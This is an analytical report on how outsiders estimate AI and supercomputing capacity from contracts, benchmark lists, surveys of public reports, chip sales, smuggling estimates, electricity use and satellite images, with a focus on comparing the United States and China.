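The NSA's largest publicly reported supercomputing contract shows how much an estimate of computing capacity from spending depends on its assumptions. HPCwire's *HPE Wins $2B GreenLake HPC-as-a-Service Deal with NSA* (2021) describes a ten-year, $2 billion agreement under which HPE supplies computers as a service for deep learning and data analysis. If the whole sum bought machines like El Capitan, they would reach 6 exaflop/s on HPL.

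But part of the payment must cover staff, maintenance and HPE's profit, and HPE won't install all the hardware at once. If half the money buys hardware and each machine lasts five years, about $500 million of equipment is in use at any time. At El Capitan's price per exaflop/s, that would buy 1.5 exaflop/s. The contract also specifies servers suited to taking in large volumes of data, which may score lower on HPL than a machine designed for simulation.

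Unlike the power calculation, the budget calculation doesn't give a firm ceiling even for a single contract. Computing gets cheaper, so money spent in 2030 could buy far more speed than El Capitan's price suggests. The two estimates can still serve as a check on each other. Filling the Fort Meade centre with machines like El Capitan would cost about $1.2 billion. At $200 million a year, the HPE contract would take six years to pay for that much hardware, even if all the money went on computers. However, the contract's machines might not be at Fort Meade, and the NSA may have other suppliers.

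### Classified systems and AI purchases in 2025 and 2026

The largest documented addition to classified computing in these two years was El Capitan, which moved to Livermore's classified network in March 2025, adding the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s. The government bought it for simulations, so a count of AI purchases could easily leave it out, even though its chips are also suitable for AI.

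Lynx, a newer cluster at Livermore, poses the opposite risk, because its new high-speed network may make it look like an AI purchase although its stated purpose is simulation. Nextgov's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) reports that the project became public in July 2025 and that the cluster entered service in June 2026. Lynx supports the nuclear weapons programme, and its network, made by Cornelis, works with Nvidia, Intel and AMD chips. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) says that Lynx will serve the programme that assesses weapons without underground tests.

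The NSA's agreement with HPE is more clearly about AI, and it runs for ten years, including 2025 and 2026. HPCwire also mentions a secret cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, which Amazon had recently won. Outsiders can't tell from that sum how many AI chips the contract covers, because cloud contracts also pay for storage, software and ordinary servers.

Renting also makes it harder to say who owns the capacity. Under the HPE agreement, the NSA pays for a service, and under a cloud contract the hardware normally belongs to the provider. A count of government machines could therefore miss computers that do only secret work. Adding agency contracts to a count of company hardware could include the same chips twice.

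## Private AI clusters: evidence from surveys of public reports

Companies own most of the world's AI chips and disclose more about their computers than intelligence agencies do. A company that has built a large cluster often announces it to customers or investors, though usually without a benchmark result. Researchers can use these announcements to count the machines. Pilz and colleagues published the main survey of this kind in April 2025, covering about 500 AI supercomputers. They estimated that these held only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

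### Why companies rarely submit a result

Part of the reason is that an HPL run takes up working time. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, cost $7 billion. If the chips stay useful for five years, each hour accounts for about $160,000 of that cost. A run of four and a half hours, like LineShine's, would therefore use about $720,000 of it, and a week of tuning on the whole machine about $27 million. Both sums are less than half a percent of the hardware cost, so a company that wanted a place on the TOP500 could afford one.

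Most companies with private AI clusters have little to gain from a TOP500 entry, because the list ranks machines by 64-bit speed, which customers who train AI models don't need. A company that wants publicity can write a blog post instead, as Microsoft did in 2020, Meta in 2022 and Amazon in 2023, and choose which figures to include. Amazon advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" Nvidia A100 chips, so customers could see that the clusters were large, but rivals didn't learn the exact number of chips, which a TOP500 entry would reveal.

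Owners have reason to hide that number because it limits how large a model they can train and how many users they can serve. Big cloud companies have some reason to advertise their largest machine, but Pilz and colleagues point out that they have none to describe their many smaller ones. A survey of announcements will therefore tend to find the largest machines and miss the rest.

### What the exceptions gain

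Microsoft's Eagle is the best-known exception. Its 14,400 H100 chips were about 2% to 3% of the 475,000 to 855,000 chips that Pilz and colleagues estimate Microsoft owned at the end of 2024. Eagle's TOP500 listing advertises Microsoft's cloud to scientists and engineers.

The Italian oil company Eni entered its HPC6 machine in the November 2024 TOP500, where it ranked fifth at 478 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's announcement of that list. Oil companies use supercomputers mainly to process seismic data and simulate reservoirs, so the HPL benchmark is closer to their work than to an AI company's. Eni also has no rival AI developers to hide its computing capacity from, and a high rank may help it recruit specialists.

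Two more companies submitted large machines in November 2025, The Next Platform reports. SoftBank's CHIE-4 was the largest newcomer, in 17th place. Maximus, which provides services to the US government, entered a cluster of AMD chips with a theoretical peak of 251 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 17% of the capacity new to that list. A year later, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) linked the record low in new entries to AI data centres' demand for hardware.

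### How Pilz and colleagues counted clusters

The survey counts a machine as an AI supercomputer if it uses chips of a kind that developers use to train large models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs, and if all the chips are on one campus. When it first went into service, the machine must also have had at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading AI supercomputer at that time. By March 2025 this meant about 2,000 H100-equivalents.

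The threshold rises with the leading machine, and today it would be between 11,000 and 15,000 H100-equivalents. LineShine, with a 16-bit peak equal to that of about 11,000 H100s, would barely qualify or just miss.

The team used a program to search Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" (GPUs are the family of chips that includes the H100) in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. Further searches added the name of each country. The searches returned more than 20,000 websites, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model extracted the names and chip counts of any clusters they mentioned. Removing obvious duplicates left about 2,500 possible machines, which the researchers then checked by hand.

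They also used the TOP500, which lists the number of accelerator cores in a machine but often not the number of chips. Since every chip of one model has the same number of cores, they could divide the machine's total by the cores per chip to get the chip count. An H100 counts as 132 cores, so Eagle, with 1,900,800 accelerator cores, has 14,400 H100s. The team tested this method on machines with known chip counts, and it worked.

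The full dataset had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 355 of them before calculating any shares:

| Reason for removal | Entries |
|---|---|
| Not yet running in March 2025 | 113 |
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | 99 |
| Possible duplicate of another entry | 92 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | 36 |
| Existence or details too uncertain | 15 |
| **Left for analysis** | **470** |

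The many possible duplicates show how often one machine appears under several names, as LineShine did. The team removed any entry it thought had more than a 25% chance of being a duplicate, so it probably removed some distinct machines too.

A survey of public reports also repeats their mistakes. The dataset lists 160,000 chips for China's Tianhe-3, a figure that The Next Platform calculated from a rumoured speed and that is probably too high. This count does not distort the survey's main results, because the dataset lists almost no 16-bit performance for these chips.

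### What the survey found

Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and joint projects made up the rest. Governments tend to be more open about their machines than companies are, so this shift is probably real, and better coverage would most likely make the companies' share larger.

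Colossus was the largest machine in March 2025. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips (about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the similar H200) and needed about 300 megawatts of power. El Capitan, the largest government machine, had 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips and less than a fiftieth of Colossus's speed.

Between those dates the speed of the leading machines doubled every nine months. Operators bought 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Hardware cost and power use roughly doubled every year.

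The United States hosted about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%. These are the survey's most quoted figures, and their reliability depends on which machines the survey missed.

### How much the survey missed

Pilz and colleagues compared their chip counts with public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made by the end of 2024:

| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Coverage |
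|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 (for China) | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 1 million | none | 0% |
| All chips assessed | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–12.5% |

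The percentages are those in the paper, but the rounded counts for the H100 and H200 give 18% to 33%, slightly lower than the stated range. The automated searches included the terms "H100 cluster" and "A100 cluster" but not the names of Google's chips, which may have widened the gap a little. The gap exists mainly because Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to publicise their successes, while Google installs its chips in its own data centres and has little reason to publish how many it has.

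A comparison by company shows equally uneven coverage. "Hopper" is Nvidia's name for the generation of chips that includes the H100.

| Company | Estimated chips, end of 2024 | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 H100s | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 GPUs | 57,000 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 H100s | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 H100s | 8,000 | 5% |
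| ByteDance | 310,000 Hoppers | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon | 200,000 H100s | none | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 H100s | none | 0% |
| Tencent | 230,000 Hoppers | none | 0% |

Some of these estimates cover only purchases made in 2024, and nobody outside the companies can verify them. CoreWeave's 23% appears to be a share of its whole fleet of 250,000 chips, not of the 175,000 in the table. The paper's text gives 10% for Amazon. The difference probably comes from clusters of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 without saying whether each was on one campus.

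Google's 5% is also too high, because it leaves out TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and that TPUs supply almost 4 million of them. The survey therefore missed nearly all the capacity of Google, which is now the world's largest owner of AI compute.

Pilz and colleagues also checked their data against the 25 largest known training runs. They had a plausible machine for about half of them, including Colossus for xAI's Grok-3, but none for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had official confirmation of the match for only a third.

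The team compared its total for China with an estimate of the country's 16-bit capacity by the market research firm IDC. Coverage was between 10% and 20% every year from 2020 to 2024. The tables show much lower coverage, close to zero, for Chinese companies and for chips made for China, because many Chinese announcements give a cluster's total speed but not its chips. These clusters count only towards the national total.

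### What the survey can show about national shares

The ratio between the two countries' true capacities depends on how completely the survey covers each:

$$\frac{\text{China}}{\text{United States}} = \frac{15\%}{75\%}\times\frac{\text{coverage of the United States}}{\text{coverage of China}}$$

If the survey covers both countries equally well, China has a fifth of the American capacity. If it covers 20% of Chinese machines but 10% of American ones, China has a tenth, and if it covers 10% of Chinese machines and 20% of American ones, China has two-fifths. For the two countries to have equal capacity, the survey would have to cover American machines five times as completely as Chinese ones. IDC's figures make that very unlikely, unless IDC has also missed most of China's capacity.

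The survey therefore supports the conclusion that the United States was well ahead in early 2025, but it does not establish a precise share for China. Pilz and colleagues call the distribution "broadly representative" and the country data robust, because they could check the data against other sources. But the only national total they found was for China, so they had no such check on the American figure, which makes up three-quarters of the dataset.

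The result also changes with the number format. At 16 bits, the Chinese machines in the dataset have 21% of the American machines' combined speed. In H100-equivalents, which the survey mostly calculates at 8 bits, they have 13% (110,000 against 850,000). The paper's text says the American total is "almost 9 times larger", which matches neither figure.

Changes over time are even less reliable. China's share in the dataset rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and the team doesn't know whether the rise was real. One machine, OceanLight, could account for much of the rise. It supplied nearly a third of the Chinese total at the end of 2021, and without it China's share would have been about 31% instead of 40%. The team had also been unsure whether OceanLight's processors count as AI chips.

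Other publications have dropped these reservations. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's briefing, states that the United States "controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute" and dates the figures to 2025–26. The 75% is a share of a 10–20% sample, but the briefing presents it as a share of the world total. The briefing also treats the location of the machines as control over them, although companies rent out many of these machines to customers abroad.

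Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch AI's data more carefully, describing the Chinese figures as lower bounds. That is right for China's absolute capacity, but 15% isn't necessarily a lower bound on China's share, because the survey also missed most American machines.

Later estimates based on chip sales and trade suggest that 15% was too high. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by then, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Including smuggled chips at the median estimate would raise the Chinese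 share from just over 5% to about 8%.

China's share may also have fallen since the survey, so the later figures don't prove the survey was wrong. The American share has hardly changed.

### Why the Chinese search method is secret

Pilz and colleagues describe their searches in enough detail for others to repeat, except for China. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for Chinese clusters, and the team also used published compilations, but the paper doesn't name the compilations or describe the method. The paper says that after earlier public reports cited Chinese websites, some of the pages lost information or had their content replaced with malware, and the team feared that naming its own sources would destroy them too.

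According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the public version of the data hides the names of Chinese clusters, removes their links and rounds every number to one significant figure. Rounding can change a single value by as much as a third, though these errors partly cancel out in a total. Only 286 of the 482 records Epoch AI describes have a link to a source, presumably because most of the others are Chinese.

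Outsiders therefore can't check the 15%. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data on request, but a government that disputed the figure would have no published evidence to examine. The precaution is still reasonable, because Chinese announcements are already hard to use. Some give a speed without the number format, some combine several campuses, and others report only the number of server racks. Chinese owners also have reason not to disclose chips that US export rules restrict, especially smuggled ones.

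### The largest clusters in late 2026

Epoch AI has deprecated the survey's dataset, now called *GPU clusters*, and replaced it with a database of AI data centres that draws on building permits and satellite images as well as public reports. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the new database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Coverage has improved since the survey, but the true figure could still be under a third.

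The new database counts sites rather than machines. Buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart can count as one data centre, even if no network connects them. It also calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit performance, which gives the same result as using 16-bit performance for chips that, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

These are the five largest sites in the 99-site version of Epoch AI's database, with the users that Epoch AI lists for each:

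| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

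Epoch AI now lists xAI's clusters under the name SpaceXAI. The numbers change quickly, and a version of the database with 96 sites listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts. All five sites are in the United States, and each has more than 50 times the capacity of Eagle.

The leading AI machines have grown faster than the survey forecast. Pilz and colleagues extended past trends and expected the largest machine to reach 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and a million in June 2027. Prometheus had about 760,000 by the end of May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 passed a million before the end of the year. The leading machine's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the survey. Part of the difference may come from the looser definition of a site.

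Individual projects often run late. In June, Epoch AI projected that Prometheus would have a million H100-equivalents by October, about 30% more than its later estimate. It also expected New Carlisle to pass 800,000 in June, but its *AI data centers updates* records this happening in October.

Another ranking, described in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, instead puts Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus on top because it combines several campuses in each region. The Columbus group exceeds a gigawatt, but only about half of that serves AI. Comparing countries by their largest cluster therefore requires a rule for which campuses count as one cluster.

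Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. But the owner is often not the user, as the table shows for OpenAI and Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a separate dataset that Epoch AI started in September 2026 to track who uses the chips.

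The new database still has few Chinese sites. Globaia's *The Build-out* counted three among 86 and attributed this to the limits of open sources rather than to a lack of construction. Epoch AI has since added others. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 81,000 for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The largest known Chinese sites are less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2, but China may have larger sites that have not been identified.

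Estimates of computing capacity can be far off even for a known site. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, though its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had replaced most of the Huawei chips it had assumed were there with a mixture that includes 83,600 of Nvidia's much slower H20 chips.

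## Evidence from chip supply, electricity and satellite images

A survey of public reports can find only the clusters that somebody has described. Physical evidence depends much less on an operator's willingness to disclose information. AI chips must be made, powered and cooled, so outsiders can estimate capacity from chip sales, electricity supplies and the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of all three kinds. Where companies have since disclosed the true figures, its estimates ranged from 15% too low to 80% too high.

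### Chip supply

A country's stock of AI chips follows from a simple sum:

$$\text{stock} = \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports} - \text{losses and retirements}$$

Imports here include smuggled chips. The terms are hard to fill in because chip companies usually report revenue rather than the number of chips they sell.

To estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, Epoch AI starts with the revenue the company reports from computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, using what executives tell investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. In the last quarter of that year, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, which is 260,000 to 330,000 chips at $33,000 to $42,000 each.

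Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 8% above his figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell. Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, or assumed too high a price for Blackwell.

Google's TPUs are harder to count. Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which reported $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to TPUs. It estimates the price of each model from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin, and gets $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the newer v7. At those prices, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips or one million v7 chips, so the count depends heavily on the mix of models. Epoch AI bases that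 mix largely on conversations with experts, and Google has not disclosed any data that could be used to check it. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to two million H100s, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You).

The largest known error concerns Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them, and a month later Amazon put the number at 1.4 million. Epoch AI had counted about a million chips at two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, and extrapolated from that count to the whole fleet. If the count was about right, the two sites held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, so most of the error came from the extrapolation.

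For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also obtained parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI settles on 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 Nvidia H100s. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei's output is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

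Epoch AI adds up sales by six chip designers and estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. It leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, among others, and thinks these omissions come to less than 10% of the total. The figure of "more than 15 million", which Chinese coverage of the TOP500 still used in November 2026, is now far too low. It comes from a database release in January, which The Decoder covered in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If quarterly sales kept up the 2.5-fold annual growth reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), 2026 would add about 25 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to around 45 million, though some of those chips would not yet be installed.

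Fast growth also makes retirements almost irrelevant. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of sales would dominate the stock even if chips never wore out. With 2.5-fold annual growth, those two years account for

$$\frac{1 + 0.4}{1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots} = \frac{1.4}{1/0.6} = 84\%$$

of everything ever sold. Scrapping every older chip would therefore reduce the total by only 16%.

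Dividing the world total among countries requires trade data. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a new Epoch AI tool that combines customs records with domestic production to map where chips end up. The American share of 72% and the Chinese share of about 10% come from this tool.

### China's stock and smuggled chips

Epoch AI's publications contain enough figures to reconstruct China's stock at the end of 2025:

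| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, sold 2024–25 | 710,000 |
| Nvidia H20, legal imports 2024–25 | 220,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, sold 2024–25 | 35,000 |
| Other legal imports and Chinese chips | about 200,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| **Total** | **about 1.8 million** |

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is the smallest of the named sources and the best documented. It stated in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, of which about 110,000 were Siyuan 590s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had obtained between 1.1 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. The first three rows account for all but about 200,000 of these. The fourth row is that remainder, which is probably mostly the A800 and H800 chips that Nvidia could legally sell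 to China until October 2023.

Smuggling is by far the most uncertain row. At the low end of the range it supplied about a fifth of China's stock, and at the high end more than half. Epoch AI estimates it in two ways:

- **Diversion** counts chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations and then scales them up for cases that nobody detected. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents.
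- **Resale** counts chips on sale inside China, where selling them is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000) and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is 700,000.

Two cases make up 89% of the alleged diversions. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may or may not have gone to China.

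The detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of all diversion, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the estimate varies eightfold across that range. Epoch AI chose the central value partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so that value is little better than an educated guess.

Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, which gives a narrower range than either one. The narrower range would be justified if the estimates' errors were independent, but both estimates include several of the same cases and may include some of the same chips. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the published range.

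Other estimates are lower but overlap with it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. CNAS (2025) calculated from the sellers' claims that about 100,000 H100s were in stock in December 2024, but called the data patchy and likely unreliable. It estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, but this is probably Epoch AI's own estimate of 466,000, so it shouldn't serve as confirmation.

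Customs records offer a more independent clue to smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because smugglers have to deceive the exporting country but have less reason to deceive the importing one. If the servers provided as much computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be the same chips as in the indictments, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

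Even an accurate count of sales can overstate how many chips are running. In November 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into mainland China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so counting these chips as installed would raise the estimate of China's stock by a third.

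### Why Sunway and LineShine chips escape the count

The processors in OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and LineShine don't appear in any of these figures. State institutions had them made for particular machines, so there is no public sales revenue to divide by price to estimate how many were made. Chips made and used in the same country don't pass through customs either. Epoch AI argues that it would have heard of any other company selling AI chips on the scale of AMD or Amazon, but that argument applies only to companies that need customers.

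Total factory output wouldn't easily reveal supercomputers missing from the TOP500. If each silicon wafer yielded 40 usable LX2 processors, an illustrative figure, LineShine's 45,360 processors would take about 1,100 wafers. A large chip factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so an analyst would need to know what it made for each customer.

The absence of LineShine and OceanLight from the TOP500 hardly matters for counting China's AI compute. LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s and OceanLight to about 6,000, which together is less than 1% of the country's estimated stock of AI compute. But someone using the list to count 64-bit scientific computing would miss the fastest known machines in the country.

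### Electricity

The power a data centre needs is

$$\text{power} = \text{chip rating} \times \text{number of chips} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{building overhead}.$$

The chip rating is the maximum power the chip is designed to draw, 700 watts for an H100. The server overhead covers the other processors, memory, fans and network, and is about 2.03. The building overhead covers cooling and losses in power equipment, and is about 1.1 in an efficient building. For Colossus, with 200,000 chips, the formula gives

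$$700\ \text{W} \times 200{,}000 \times 2.03 \times 1.1 \approx 313\ \text{megawatts},$$

close to the 300 megawatts that Pilz and colleagues report.

Analysts choose slightly different overheads. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia's chips from data sheets. For other makers' chips it uses 1.74, derived from the specifications of a newer Nvidia server. Its building overhead is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, partly to allow for extra cooling on hot days. For other makers' chips, the product of the two overheads is 2.1 or 2.4, compared with 2.2 in the formula above, so the result changes by less than 10%.

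Running the formula backwards turns a known power supply into a chip count, and here the assumed chip makes an enormous difference. The table shows what 100 megawatts could support:

| Assumed chip | Rating (watts) | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 400 | 112,000 | 17,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, mostly 910C | – | 60,000 | 43,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
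| Nvidia B200 in a GB200 server | 1,200 | 37,000 | 93,000 |

The Huawei row uses the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI estimates for the company's Horinger site and a building overhead of 1.1. The amount of computing that the same electricity supports differs more than fivefold between the first row and the last, so an outsider who knows a Chinese site's power supply, but not whether it holds H20s or smuggled B200s, knows rather little about its capacity. For example, when Epoch AI corrected its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site, the power estimate changed by 1% and the compute estimate by 45%.

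The amount of computing capacity per megawatt also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of power for computing and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow by two-thirds, while computing capacity would grow to about four and a half times its earlier level, because Google is likely to fill the new space with far more efficient chips.

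Power figures, like HPL speeds, also need a label saying what they cover. The Decoder reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January release needed more than 10 gigawatts. That is about 670 watts each, slightly less than the rated power of a single H100, so the figure probably covers only the chips. Including servers and buildings would more than double the total.

Outsiders learn about a site's power supply from company statements, grid operators and permits, or from substations and turbines visible in satellite images. The supply sets only an upper limit on the power the site's computers use, as at the NSA's Fort Meade centre.

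### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite images that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. The cooling equipment is usually a set of rectangular units with fans, placed on the roof or beside the building. Knowing a company's usual design also helps. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the area and recognised buildings like ones they had already identified in Indiana.

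They estimate a site's capacity from its cooling. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, Epoch AI fitted a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the space it takes up. Then

$$\text{computing power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}},$$

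where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The last step converts megawatts into chips with the power formula, using Epoch AI's sales and ownership data to guess which chips the owner had at the time.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building states a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which by the industry's standard conversion is

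$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396\ \text{W} \approx 211.7\ \text{megawatts}.$$

The estimate was within 1%. Epoch AI has found only one other case with a known cooling capacity, and the model was nearly exact there too. When compared with other kinds of estimates, such as those based on chip counts, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figure. Overall, Epoch AI expects a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. These results make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it after seeing some of the reference figures.

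Misidentified equipment causes much bigger errors. Epoch AI's first estimate for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside.

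Permits can fill some of these gaps. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often buy enough generators to cover a site's full load, but they increasingly don't at the largest AI sites, and plans change after the permit is issued. For Stargate Abilene in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates from different sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and chose 147. Other countries publish fewer such documents, so estimates there rely more on satellite images.

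Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers and probably hold ordinary servers. Floor area alone would have led to a large overestimate. The steps for the rest were:

1. The cooling on the four finished buildings outside the northern zone implies 286 megawatts for computing.
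2. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the district, which leaves about 216 megawatts.
3. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, with 170 megawatts between them. Some of the fans had coloured "ghosts" in the images, which means they were turning, and at one building water vapour hung above the cooling towers.
4. Assuming that Huawei installs chips four months after sale, the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
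5. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The final range spans a factor of four, much wider than the uncertainty about power alone. Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's sales and found that the site would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold by then. That shows the estimate is possible, but it isn't independent evidence, because they had used the same sales data to decide which chips to assume.

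SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model to companies instead of publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method focuses on energy calculations and doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images. Another team might therefore identify different equipment in the same image.

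### Floors, ceilings and locations

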